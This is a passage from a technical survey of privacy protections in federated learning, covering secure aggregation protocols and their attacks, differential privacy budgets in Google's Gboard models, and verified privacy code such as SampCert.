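The theorem states that the server and any clients colluding with it learn nothing from the protocol except the sum of the other clients' inputs. To prove this, Bonawitz and colleagues construct a simulator, a program that takes only that sum and the colluders' own inputs and produces a fake record of everything the colluders would have seen. No efficient algorithm can tell the fake record from a real one, so the real one cannot contain usable information about individual inputs beyond what the sum reveals.

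The theorem assumes that the key exchange, encryption and random-number generator are secure, and that collusion is limited. A malicious server could try to collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that C is present and others that C has dropped out. The version of the protocol for malicious servers therefore adds a round in which clients sign the list of survivors. Each client helps with unmasking only after it has seen $t$ signatures on the list it received.

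Two conflicting lists would need $2t$ signatures. If $n_C$ of the $n$ clients collude, they can sign both lists, but honest clients sign only one, so the server can collect at most $n + n_C$ signatures. It therefore fails if

$$2t > n + n_C .$$

With 1,000 clients, a threshold of 667 protects against a server colluding with up to 333 of them. Any sum the server obtains then includes inputs from at least 334 honest clients.

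Finally, the clients must be authentic. Otherwise, the server could pose as B and C, receive all the shares of A's secrets, and unmask A's input. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that a registry the server cannot forge ties each key to a client. In an earlier version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues accepted the risk of impersonation as essentially inevitable for phones that cannot authenticate each other, and argued that the key-exchange code was small enough for outsiders to audit.

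The theorem guarantees privacy but not a correct result. A hostile client can make the protocol fail, or send double its real update, which the masks would hide. Clients could prove that their inputs are within an allowed range, but in 2017 even one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

In a test between data centres, 1,000 clients with 100,000 numbers each finished in about 28 seconds. In a separate simulation, the server's computing time rose from 5 seconds to nearly 7 minutes when 30% of the clients dropped out. Both tests used the version for honest-but-curious servers, without signatures or the extra round.

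### Willow: one message per client

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but the need to keep phones online for several rounds has limited its use. If ten phones become available every second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first will have gone offline by then.

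*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024; presented at CRYPTO 2025) is a protocol in which each client sends a single encrypted message and then leaves. The server can add the encrypted messages without reading them. A small committee of "decryptors", 100 in the experiments, then helps the server decrypt only the total. If the server may be malicious, a committee of "verifiers" also checks that the server has counted each client at most once.

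Willow therefore relies on an honest majority in each committee, and its proof holds even if any number of the other clients are corrupt. Only committee members need registered identities, which is much easier than registering every phone.

| Protocol | Who may follow the rules but pool what they see | Who may break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, basic | The server and fewer than $t$ clients | Clients only, if the server is honest |
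| 2017, with signatures | Also covered | The server and fewer than a third of the clients |
| Willow, basic | The server | Any number of clients and a minority of decryptors |
| Willow, with verifiers | Also covered | The server, any number of clients and a minority of each committee |

The guarantee in the last row is weaker than the 2017 protocol's in one respect, although it looks like the strongest. A malicious server may exclude honest clients of its choice, and Willow's formal definition sets no minimum for how many must remain, whereas the 2017 protocol does. The announcement of TACITA, a rival protocol, also objects that Willow does not prevent the server from manipulating the encrypted inputs (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2025).

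Gascón and Raykova describe a new Google system that also combines one message per phone with small committees. It adds random noise to the total and runs the protocol inside protected hardware. Android's SafetyCore service will use it to measure how well its safety features work, a simpler task than training a model.

### The proofs are on paper

The published security proofs for the 2017 protocol and Willow are pen-and-paper proofs. A limited search found no machine-checked proof of either, though one may exist.

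Pen-and-paper proofs can contain mistakes that reviewers miss. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped design Willow, found a gap in Willow's proof. Willow uses zero-knowledge proofs, which establish facts about secret data without revealing it. They showed that these zero-knowledge proofs need a stronger security property to rule out attacks in which someone submits a ciphertext related to another client's. A machine-checked proof would have had to state which property each step used, so it might well have exposed the gap earlier.

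A machine-checked proof would still rest on assumptions. The 2017 proof of security against malicious servers treats a hash function (which scrambles data into a short code) as perfectly random. This is a standard idealisation, but no real hash function satisfies it exactly.

### What the sum still reveals

Even a flawless protocol gives the server the sum, which may reveal a lot about the data. If four hospitals each compute a FedSGD gradient on 16 records, their combined gradient is that of a single batch of 64 records. If the network has a suitable first layer, the cascade attack can often recover almost the whole batch from this gradient. The server could then read the recovered records, though it would not know which hospital each came from. The rounding that secure aggregation requires might disrupt the attack, but the security theorem does not guarantee this.

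Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, tried to measure the leakage with mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. For one FedSGD round with $N$ clients, they proved that the mutual information between a client's update and the sum is at most

$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1},$$

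where $B$ is the batch size, $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and $C$ depends on their distribution. The idea is that the other clients' updates act as noise that hides the target's. The second term is the leakage if all the gradients follow the same bell curve, and the first allows for departures from it.

Both terms shrink roughly as $1/N$, so going from 10 clients to 20 roughly halves the bound. Each additional client lowers the bound by less than the one before, although Elkordy and colleagues call the reduction linear. The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

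To test this, they divided two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, among 50 simulated clients. They repeatedly drew new batches, recorded the target's update alongside the sum, and trained a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between the two. With more than 20 clients, one FedSGD round leaked less than 2% of the information in the target's batch on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

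Leakage accumulated roughly linearly over the rounds, as predicted. FedSGD leaked less than FedAvg over a fixed number of rounds but learned more slowly. By the time it reached 85% accuracy on MNIST, it had leaked 0.11% of the client's data, compared with 0.058% for FedAvg.

A figure just under 5% does not rule out the complete exposure of one picture, because 5% of the information in a batch of 32 pictures is as much as 1.6 whole pictures contain. The theorem also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and its model of gradients excludes networks with ReLU. Experiments with clients whose data differed showed the same downward trend, but they do not prove it.

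The more basic problem is that mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when some clients are fully exposed. If a sum completely exposed one client in 1,000 and revealed nothing about the others, the average leakage would be 0.1%.

The sum can expose one participant's data in a simple text model with a separate weight for each word. If only one participant typed a certain word, the sum's entry for that word equals that participant's gradient entry. Secure aggregation conceals who typed the word, but a rare surname or a home address can identify its owner.

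Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the sum is not differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$. They consider these cases unlikely in practice, partly because they assume that clients' data are alike. That assumption seems weak for text, since people's names, addresses and friends differ. Differential privacy requires a limit that holds for every client, however unusual, so designers add noise to the sum.

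The server can also expose a client by comparing sums. Suppose it runs the protocol once with A, B and C, and once with only A and B. If their inputs stay the same, it can subtract the second sum, 12, from the first, 21, to learn that C holds 9. Real updates usually change between rounds, which makes this harder.

### Fake clients and altered models

A server that controls B and C knows their updates, so it can subtract them from the sum to get A's. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many false identities.

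The attack is consistent with the theorem, under which colluders learn the sum of the remaining inputs. When only one input remains, that sum is the input itself. The 2017 protocol guards against this by limiting the share of colluding clients, but the limit helps only if the clients' identities are real. A registry can stop the server from impersonating an existing phone, but someone must also stop the server from registering thousands of invented ones. If the same company runs both the server and the registry, users must again trust that company.

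Willow does not require ordinary clients to have registered identities, so attackers can mount Sybil attacks, as Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge. Even if every other contribution is fake, enough noise in the total can still protect the targeted client.

A malicious server can also isolate one client's update when all the clients are real and honest. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the normal model to its target and an altered one to everyone else. The altered model makes the other clients compute gradients of zero, so the sum is again the target's update. The attack works with any number of clients, even if the secure aggregation is perfect.

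A subtler version suppresses only a few entries of the other clients' gradients. The server can then use those entries to test whether the target's data has a particular property, such as containing a certain record, while the rest of training looks more normal.

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that the protocol hides its inputs, whatever they are. But in federated learning, those inputs depend on the model the server sends, so a malicious server can influence the sum it later receives.

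Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend that clients check that they all received the same model. This would expose inconsistent models, but not a harmful model that the server sends to everyone. The malicious form of the cascade attack could pass this check, since the server can send every client the same altered biases. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 research in which a malicious server could reconstruct clients' data from aggregated gradients even with state-of-the-art protocols.

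## Differential privacy in Google's keyboard models

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum can still expose someone whose typing is unusual. For its Android keyboard, Gboard, Google limits how much any one phone can change the sum and then adds random noise. Gboard's first model with a formal differential privacy guarantee predicted the next word for people typing in Spanish. In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, McMahan and Thakurta (2022) wrote that it was, to their knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with such a guarantee.

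A year later, Google was using the method for ten languages and regional varieties and required it for every new Gboard language model, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). By May 2025, Google had replaced all the older federated models that lacked a differential privacy guarantee, according to an updated version of *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024).

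### Clipping and noise

Each phone trains on its stored typing and computes an update $\Delta$, the change in the model's weights. If the update is longer than a fixed limit $C$, the phone shrinks it to that length, which is called clipping:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right).$$

With $C = 5$, an update of $(6, 8)$ has length 10 and becomes $(3, 4)$, while $(1, 2)$ is unchanged. The server adds up the clipped updates. In the simplest version, it then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to each weight's total, where $z$ is the noise multiplier. Without clipping, one phone could send an arbitrarily large update, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping also limits how far a hostile phone can push the model in one round.

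In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a clipping norm of $C = 5$ for British English, with a noise multiplier of $z = 7$ and at least 6,500 phones per round. One phone can therefore move the average update by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 35/6,500, or about 0.005, on every weight. This noise masks any single phone's contribution, but the model can still learn a habit that thousands of phones share.

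Because the phone clips its whole update, the limit covers everything it trained on.

### Why random sampling was hard to guarantee

DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training in a data centre, limits the privacy loss over many rounds by sampling the data at random. If each round uses a random 1% of the data, an attacker does not know whether a given record was used in that round. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, explain that the trainer can then get the same guarantee for that round with roughly 1% of the noise.

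Each phone connects when its own circumstances allow, so the phones available at any moment are not a random sample, and their number varies widely through the day. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available, the server must either wait or take them all, which removes the randomness from the selection. Daly and colleagues found that Google's older system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times. In a 38-day run for a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed.

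Google had already deployed clipping and noise on phones in 2020. McMahan and Thakurta concede that this system had no meaningful formal guarantee, because the proof required uniform sampling, which the system did not ensure.

### Noise that cancels

Kairouz and colleagues proposed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), an algorithm that needs no random sampling. Its privacy proof holds for any order of participation, even one that an adversary chooses.

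The current model depends on the running total of all updates so far, so individual rounds can be very noisy as long as the total stays accurate. The algorithm therefore lets the server add noise in one round and subtract some of it later.

DP-FTRL limits the noise in its running totals by arranging the rounds in a binary tree. For four rounds, the server prepares seven noisy sums: one for each round, one for rounds 1–2, one for rounds 3–4 and one for all four. The total after three rounds is the noisy sum for rounds 1–2 plus the noisy sum for round 3, so it contains two pieces of noise. The total after four rounds contains only one, because the server uses the sum for all four. Over 2,000 rounds, no total contains more than ten pieces of noise, whereas the final total would contain 2,000 if the server added fresh noise every round.

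However, each update now enters several sums, so each sum needs more noise. How much more depends on how often a phone takes part and how far apart its turns are.

### Counting participations

Google reports the privacy loss as a number called $\rho$ (rho), where smaller means more private. In the tree,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2z^2} \sum_{v} c_v^2 ,$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times one phone contributes to the sum $v$, and the phone takes part in whichever rounds make the result largest.

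With four rounds, a phone that participates once contributes to three sums, so the squared counts add up to 3. If it participates in rounds 1 and 4, it contributes once to four sums and twice to the overall sum, which gives $4 + 2^2 = 8$. If it participates in rounds 1 and 2, it contributes once to each round's sum and twice to both the pair's sum and the overall sum, which gives $2 + 2^2 + 2^2 = 10$. Participating twice therefore more than doubles the privacy loss, and the increase is larger when the two rounds are close enough to share a pair.

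The privacy proof is easy to get wrong. In the ICML version of their paper, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that one user could contribute to the same internal sum more than once. They corrected the proof in December 2021, two months before Google announced the Spanish model.

That model trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, and each phone had to wait at least 24 hours between turns. A phone could thus take part about six times, and Xu and colleagues report that its turns were at least 313 rounds apart. Since 2,000 is not a power of two, the server splits the rounds into blocks of 1,024, 512, 256 and so on. In the worst case, four turns fall in the first block. They contribute 36 from sums over 256 rounds or fewer, 8 from the two sums over 512 rounds, and 16 from the whole block. The fifth turn adds 10 and the sixth adds 9, for a total of 79. With $z = 7$,

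$$\rho = \frac{79}{2 \times 7^2} \approx 0.81 ,$$

which is the published value.

Adding fresh noise in every round would have required a multiplier of only about 1.9 for the same $\rho$. But by round 2,000, the noise in the running total would have had a standard deviation of about $86C$ per weight, compared with $17C$ with the tree.

Google later made phones wait six days between turns. A 2023 version of the Spanish model allowed each phone at most three turns, at least 526 rounds apart. With these limits, the squares add up to 34, which lowers $\rho$ to 0.35 with the same noise.

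The number of users limits how strong the privacy guarantee can be. With 6,500 phones per round and about 830,000 in Portugal, the average gap between a phone's turns can be at most about 128 rounds. The smallest observed gap was 54 rounds, and $\rho$ for Portugal's next-word model was 1.86. Brazil has about 20 times as many phones, so the same algorithm can give its users a much stronger guarantee.

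Since then, Google has replaced the tree with more efficient patterns of noise. In the method that McMahan, Xu and Zhang developed, the server draws fresh noise $Z_t$ in round $t$ and subtracts part of the noise it used before. With one memory buffer $S$, the noise it actually adds is

$$\hat{Z}_t = Z_t - \omega S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \theta S_{t-1} + \hat{Z}_t ,$$

where $\omega$ sets how much old noise the server cancels and $\theta$ how quickly the buffer fades. The production version uses four buffers. For the Indonesian model, changing from the tree to this method reduced $\rho$ from 0.94 to 0.20 with almost the same participation pattern and slightly better predictions.

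### From rho to epsilon

The number $\rho$ belongs to a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. For an output $o$, the privacy loss

$$L = \ln \frac{P(\mathcal{A}(D) = o)}{P(\mathcal{A}(D') = o)}$$

measures how strongly $o$ suggests that the dataset was $D$ and not $D'$, which lacks one phone's data. A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every such pair and every $\alpha > 1$,

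$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(\alpha - 1)L}\right] \le e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha\rho} ,$$

with $o$ drawn from $\mathcal{A}(D)$. Roughly, large losses must be as rare as they would be if $L$ followed a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. With Gaussian noise, the worst-case loss follows exactly that curve. The measure is convenient because the $\rho$ values of successive training runs simply add up.

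To convert $\rho$ into the more familiar $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, one can use the fact that the chance of a loss above $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-(\varepsilon-\rho)^2/4\rho}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For the 2022 Spanish model with $\delta = 10^{-10}$, this is $0.81 + 2\sqrt{0.81 \times 23.03} \approx 9.4$. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports 8.9.

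Both figures describe the same noise. The formula gives the higher figure because it overestimates how often large losses occur and treats every loss above $\varepsilon$ as a complete failure. Under the actual definition, a loss just above $\varepsilon$ contributes little to $\delta$. In later reports, Google calculates the whole loss distribution numerically, which gives about 8.5 here. This is why several later models have an $\varepsilon$ of 9.01, barely above 8.9, despite a worse $\rho$ of 0.89.

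### What an attacker could learn

An $\varepsilon$ of 8.9 means that, ignoring the tiny $\delta$, seeing the result of training can multiply an attacker's odds by at most $e^{8.9}$, or about 7,300. Someone who was 50% sure that a phone's data was in the training set could become 99.99% sure, and someone who was 0.1% sure could become 88% sure.

But the noise almost never produces a factor that large. Even in the worst case, the privacy loss for the 2022 model has a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 1.27. The median run would multiply the attacker's odds by about 2.2, and only one run in 20 would multiply them by more than 18.

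Another way to read $\rho$ is to suppose that a coin flip decides whether a phone's data is included. The attacker knows everyone else's data, sees every noisy total, and must guess the result. With Gaussian noise, the best possible guess is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\rho/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For the Spanish model this is 74%. The table applies the same calculation to other Gboard models, all with $\delta = 10^{-10}$:

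| Model | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in odds | Best accuracy on the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil (2024) | about 0.014 | 0.994 | 2.7 times | 53% |
| English (by 2025) | 0.29 | 4.84 | 126 times | 65% |
| Spanish, Spain (2023) | 0.35 | 5.37 | 215 times | 66% |
| Spanish, Spain (2022) | 0.81 | 8.9 | 7,300 times | 74% |
| Spanish, Mexico (by 2025) | 1.39 | 11.58 | 107,000 times | 80% |
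| Portuguese, Portugal (2023) | 1.86 | 13.69 | 880,000 times | 83% |

The Brazilian model's figure is low because each training round used more than 12,000 phones and each phone could take part in at most two of the 2,000 rounds.

### Are these budgets too loose?

Sceptics argue that a guarantee permitting a 7,300-fold change in odds is too weak to be called a guarantee. Theory partly supports them, since Kairouz and colleagues write that meaningful guarantees assume $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Xu and Zhang call an $\varepsilon$ of 10 "reasonable" and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 "strong", following a guide co-written by Google researchers. The threshold of 10 is a machine-learning convention and does not come from a theorem. Google launched its model for Mexico even though the model's $\varepsilon$ exceeded 10.

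Defenders reply that the bound assumes an attacker far better informed than any real one, and a phone that sends the largest allowed update in the most revealing rounds. Xu and Zhang add that research on privacy audits, which test models by attacking them, suggests less leakage than the bounds allow. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey by Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025; published in a journal in July 2026), also recommends such audits for a clearer view of practical risk. But an audit that finds little leakage may only mean that the auditors missed a better attack, as with the failed reconstructions discussed earlier.

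Some defenders go further and argue that any finite bound is better than none. Google's Smart Text Selection, which predicts what text an Android user wants to copy, is a good test case. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, report that its $\varepsilon$ was in the hundreds. They planted artificial examples, called canaries, in the training data and measured how strongly the model had memorised them. Even small amounts of noise improved the score on this measure more than twofold.

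That is good evidence for adding noise, but it does little to justify the bound. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$ and Gaussian noise, an $\varepsilon$ of 100 would let an attacker guess the coin flip with over 99.99% accuracy, so nearly all the assurance in that case comes from the canary test.

For Gboard, the theorem alone, without audits, limits an attacker who knows everything else to 74% accuracy. That is a substantial guarantee, so the sceptics' argument from $e^{\varepsilon}$ is weaker here than it looks.

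A better objection is that each figure covers only one training run. Google has published $\rho$ values of 0.81, 0.35, 0.89 and 0.202 for four models for Spanish speakers in Spain. If one phone contributed to all four, its total would be about 2.25. The simple formula then gives an $\varepsilon$ of 16.7, and the attacker's best accuracy rises from 74% to 86%. Google compares its individual models favourably with the 2020 US census, which used a $\rho$ of 2.63, but a phone that contributes to several models could approach that level. The published figures also leave out the privacy loss from tuning runs and from choosing the final version.

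Useful models do not necessarily need such loose budgets. In 2023, a private US English model performed about as well as its non-private predecessor. People picked its suggestions 0.39% less often, but the suggestions were slightly more accurate. Better noise patterns have since reduced the privacy loss without harming predictions, and in 2026 Google trained an English model with a third of the previous budget and found no loss in typing performance. Much of the earlier looseness came from the algorithm and the irregular availability of phones, so users' needs never fully justified it.

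### What the theorem leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much any one phone's participation can affect what the model reveals, but it allows the model to reveal facts about groups. If people in a town often type the name of a local clinic, the model may learn this, and someone could draw conclusions about a resident who has never used Gboard. This does not violate the guarantee, because removing any one phone would hardly change what the model learned.

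The guarantee protects individual devices, but a person's information may be on several. If someone's phone and tablet both contribute, $\rho$ can be up to four times as large. For the 2022 model, the simple formula would then give an $\varepsilon$ of about 20.5, up from 9.4. If five people type a friend's home address on their own phones, $\rho$ for the group is up to 25 times as large, and the attacker's best accuracy could exceed 99.9%. That friend gets no useful guarantee, even if their own phone never took part.

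The theorem also gives no guarantee to people whose details appear on the public web pages that Google used to pretrain the models. Pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds of training on phones in one test, which improved the guarantee for phone users.

The guarantee depends on the server adding the noise, an assumption that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Google published the core code, but phone owners could not check that its servers ran it. Errors in the code could weaken the guarantee even if Google was honest.

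### Who adds the noise

Gboard uses central differential privacy, in which the server adds the noise. In July 2025, *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) still described that server as trusted. For two of the 2023 models, Spanish and US English, Google also used secure aggregation, which hid individual updates from the server. The server still received the exact sum and added the noise afterwards.

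In local differential privacy, each phone adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it, like the survey respondents who flipped their own coins. Users then need to trust only their own device and its software. But with 6,500 phones, the sum of the updates contains about 81 times as much noise as in the central version, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of phones. That much noise would probably obscure most of what a language model could learn from the updates.

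Distributed differential privacy combines small amounts of local noise with secure aggregation. Each phone adds about 1/81 of the noise that the local version would require, which is too little by itself to protect the phone's update. The server sees only the sum of the updates, in which the noise adds up to as much as in the central version.

| Version | Who adds the noise | Whom users must trust | Noise in the sum of 6,500 updates |
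|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | The server, to add the noise and protect what it receives | $zC$ |
| Local | Each phone, in full | Only their own phone | about $81\,zC$ |
| Distributed | Each phone, a small share | The server to follow the protocol, and enough other phones to add their share | $zC$ |

Smart Text Selection used distributed differential privacy, so its guarantee held even against an honest-but-curious server, though with a very large $\varepsilon$. Gboard's values of $\varepsilon$ were much smaller but applied only to people outside a trusted server, so comparing the two by $\varepsilon$ alone would be misleading. Hartmann and Kairouz found that the distributed version could match the accuracy of central noise while sending only 12 bits per weight.

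Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *DDP-SA*, propose a variant in which each client adds noise to its update and then splits the result into random-looking shares for several intermediate servers. The training server receives only the combined result. They report much higher accuracy than with local noise alone, but the individual noisy updates stay hidden only if at least one intermediate server does not pool its shares with the others.

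A malicious server can still defeat the distributed version. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that it could tamper with the key exchange in secure aggregation or add fake phones that contribute no noise. If half the phones in a round omit their share of the noise, $\rho$ for that round doubles. If 6,499 of the 6,500 phones are fake, only the real phone's own small share of noise protects its update.

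## Checking privacy code by proof and by attack

The privacy figures for Gboard describe an algorithm, and they apply to a real model only if the program that trains it clips every update, draws its noise from the right distribution and correctly counts how often each phone takes part. Mistakes are hard to notice because the output should look random anyway, and a program that adds too little noise produces a better model.

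Besides reading the code carefully, programmers can try to prove that it has the required properties, or attack it and measure what leaks.

### How rounding can give a person away

Privacy theorems often assume noise drawn from the real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. These numbers are close together near zero and further apart away from it.

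Suppose a toy machine keeps only three significant digits. It counts the patients with a rare disease, adds Laplace noise (a common choice for counts) and publishes the result. The true count is 1 if a certain patient is in the data and 0 otherwise. If the count is 0, the machine can publish 0.00123. If the count is 1, it would need noise of −0.99877 to publish that result, and it cannot represent that number. The nearest values it can represent, −0.999 and −0.998, give 0.001 and 0.002. So anyone who sees 0.00123 knows that the patient is not in the data.

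If the noise has a scale of 1, about a third of the results that a count of 0 produces are impossible with a count of 1. No finite $\varepsilon$ covers this unless $\delta$ is about a third. Real machines keep about 16 digits, which narrows the gaps but does not close them. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mironov demonstrated the problem in 2012 and that other researchers have since built a series of attacks that exploit it.

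Using integers for both the count and the noise fixes this problem, because every integer is then a possible result from either count. The discrete Laplace distribution gives the integer $z$ a probability proportional to $e^{-|z|/t}$. Changing the count by one shifts this distribution by one step, which changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{1/t}$. The mechanism therefore has $\varepsilon = 1/t$ and $\delta = 0$.

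The program still has to draw from this distribution without rounding, although $e^{-1/t}$ is not a fraction. An algorithm by Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) manages this with coins whose odds are fractions. To imitate a coin that lands heads with probability $e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, it flips coins with heads probabilities $\gamma$, $\gamma/2$, $\gamma/3$ and so on until one lands tails. The chance that this happens on an odd-numbered flip is

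$$1 - \gamma + \frac{\gamma^2}{2} - \frac{\gamma^3}{6} + \dots = e^{-\gamma}.$$

The sampler flips this simulated coin until it gets tails, and the number of heads is the size of the noise. A fair coin decides the sign. If the result is "minus zero", the sampler starts again, because zero would otherwise come up twice as often as it should.

### SampCert

De Medeiros and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built SampCert, a library of such samplers. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and it contains more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in its differential privacy products.

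The basic theorems show that each sampler produces exactly the distribution it should. This is difficult to prove because a sampler flips coins in a loop that could, in principle, run forever. For the counting loop above, de Medeiros and colleagues prove that the probability of each result stops changing after a known number of passes.

Other theorems prove that if one record can change a whole-number query by at most $\Delta$ (the query's sensitivity), then discrete Laplace noise of the right size gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, and discrete Gaussian noise gives $\rho$-zCDP. The Gaussian proof uses Fourier analysis, which Lean's mathematics library already contained. SampCert also includes a machine-checked proof of the simple formula for converting $\rho$ to $\varepsilon$.

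Verification also made the code faster. SampCert has two Laplace samplers, one that is faster for small amounts of noise and one that is faster for large amounts. Because both provably produce the same distribution, the program can switch between them without risk to privacy. In tests, its Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as the one Canonne, Kamath and Steinke published.

Users still have to trust several things that the proofs do not cover. The samplers read random bytes from the operating system, and the theorems assume that these bytes are uniform and independent. Lean cannot run the verified functions directly because it treats them as mathematical objects. De Medeiros and colleagues offer two ways to run them, either through 57 lines of unverified C++ or through an automatic translation into Python via the language Dafny. Amazon deployed the translated version, so its deployment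 relies on the translator and on Python itself.

Timing is another gap. A sampler that counts coin flips takes longer to produce larger noise values, so someone who can time it precisely may learn roughly how much noise it added. De Medeiros and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The largest gap is the code around the sampler. SampCert contains verified queries, such as histograms, but Amazon deployed only the samplers because its own queries run inside a highly optimised database and would be harder to replace. The privacy theorem assumes that the stated sensitivity is correct. If a query's sensitivity is stated as 1 but one person can change the answer by 2, even correctly sampled Laplace noise gives twice the promised $\varepsilon$. In federated learning, verifying the sampler does not guarantee that the clipping code, which determines the sensitivity, or the accounting code,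 which determines how the privacy losses add up, is correct.

The proof is narrow but well chosen, because noise generation has repeatedly caused privacy failures that ordinary testing is bad at finding.

### Proofs about training

Sato (2026) comes closer to machine learning in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, which uses Isabelle, another proof assistant, to prove a privacy bound for a version of DP-SGD with clipping, random sampling and Gaussian noise. The bound is loose because its privacy loss per round falls roughly in proportion to the sampling rate, while the loss in the standard analysis falls with the square of the rate. If each round uses 1% of the data, the proved loss is about a hundred times larger than the standard one, before constant factors.

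Sato could not formalise the lemma behind the tighter analysis, and found a counterexample to the lemma as modelled. The model adds noise separately to each sampled example, so an empty batch gets no noise. If the dataset contains at most one record, any change in the weights proves that the record is there. DP-SGD normally adds noise once to the total, even when the batch is empty, so the counterexample does not apply to it. But the two versions look almost the same on paper, and someone could easily apply a proof written for one to code for the other by mistake.

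The training algorithm that Sato verifies also uses noise with real-number values, which a computer can't generate exactly, so the rounding problem applies here too. SampCert avoids this problem by verifying noise that a computer can generate.

Theorists have begun to publish machine-checked proofs alongside new results. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) came with Lean proofs of its two main theorems. *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (2026) has a Lean theorem that covers the privacy, accuracy and running time of its main algorithm, but the running-time model assumes a machine that draws exact Gaussian and Laplace noise in one step. None of these projects covers DP-FTRL, the algorithm behind Gboard's guarantees. It would be a good candidate because its published privacy proof contained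 a counting error until December 2021.

*Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage* (Kammüller, December 2025) models the whole federated protocol, again in Isabelle, with a swarm of satellites as the example. In the model, the system gives each client its share of the data, and each client computes new weights from that share. Once every client has reported, the server averages the results. The privacy property is differential privacy without a $\delta$, for datasets that differ in one item. The main theorem states that if each client's contribution is private in this sense, so is the average.

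This is unsurprising, because processing private outputs cannot make them less private. The hard part is making the contributions private in the first place, and the model has no mechanism for that. Its clients take a plain gradient step, without clipping or noise. The gradient usually changes when the data changes, so the step cannot satisfy differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$. Adding Gaussian noise would not fix this, because Gaussian noise requires a nonzero $\delta$. Kammüller describes the values of $\varepsilon$ as measured from empirical data, so the value users care about would come from experiments, not from the proof.

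A further theorem equates an attacker's advantage (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) with $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. The printed argument shows only that both quantities are 0 when $\varepsilon$ is 0 and approach 1 as it grows. The formula is a valid upper limit on the advantage, but the coin-flip survey described earlier shows that the two can differ. In that survey $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, so the formula gives an advantage of 67%, but evaders answer "yes" 75% of the time and non-evaders 25%, a difference of only 50 points.

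The model is also far from a running system in more ordinary ways. It assumes that no client drops out, and it does not track the total privacy loss over many rounds. It formally describes who sends what to whom, and someone could later add a private client to that description.

### Bugs around the noise

Many of the known bugs are in code that the SampCert proofs leave out. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and reported 13 violations. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

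Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records everything that its noise functions return. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but makes the noise functions return the recorded values. Everything computed from those values should be identical in the two runs, so any difference means raw data has bypassed the noise. The tool also compares the inputs to the noise functions. If a program doubles a count before adding noise but still declares a sensitivity of 1, the inputs differ by 2 and the tool reports an error.

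Some of the mistakes were very simple:

- In SmartNoise, a function limited the extreme values in the data and then computed its answer from the original, unlimited copy.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression set some of its noise from the lower end of a column's range and ignored the upper end.
- In Synthcity, one combination of settings reduced the noise to zero.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could spend the privacy budget twice on the same column and record it once.

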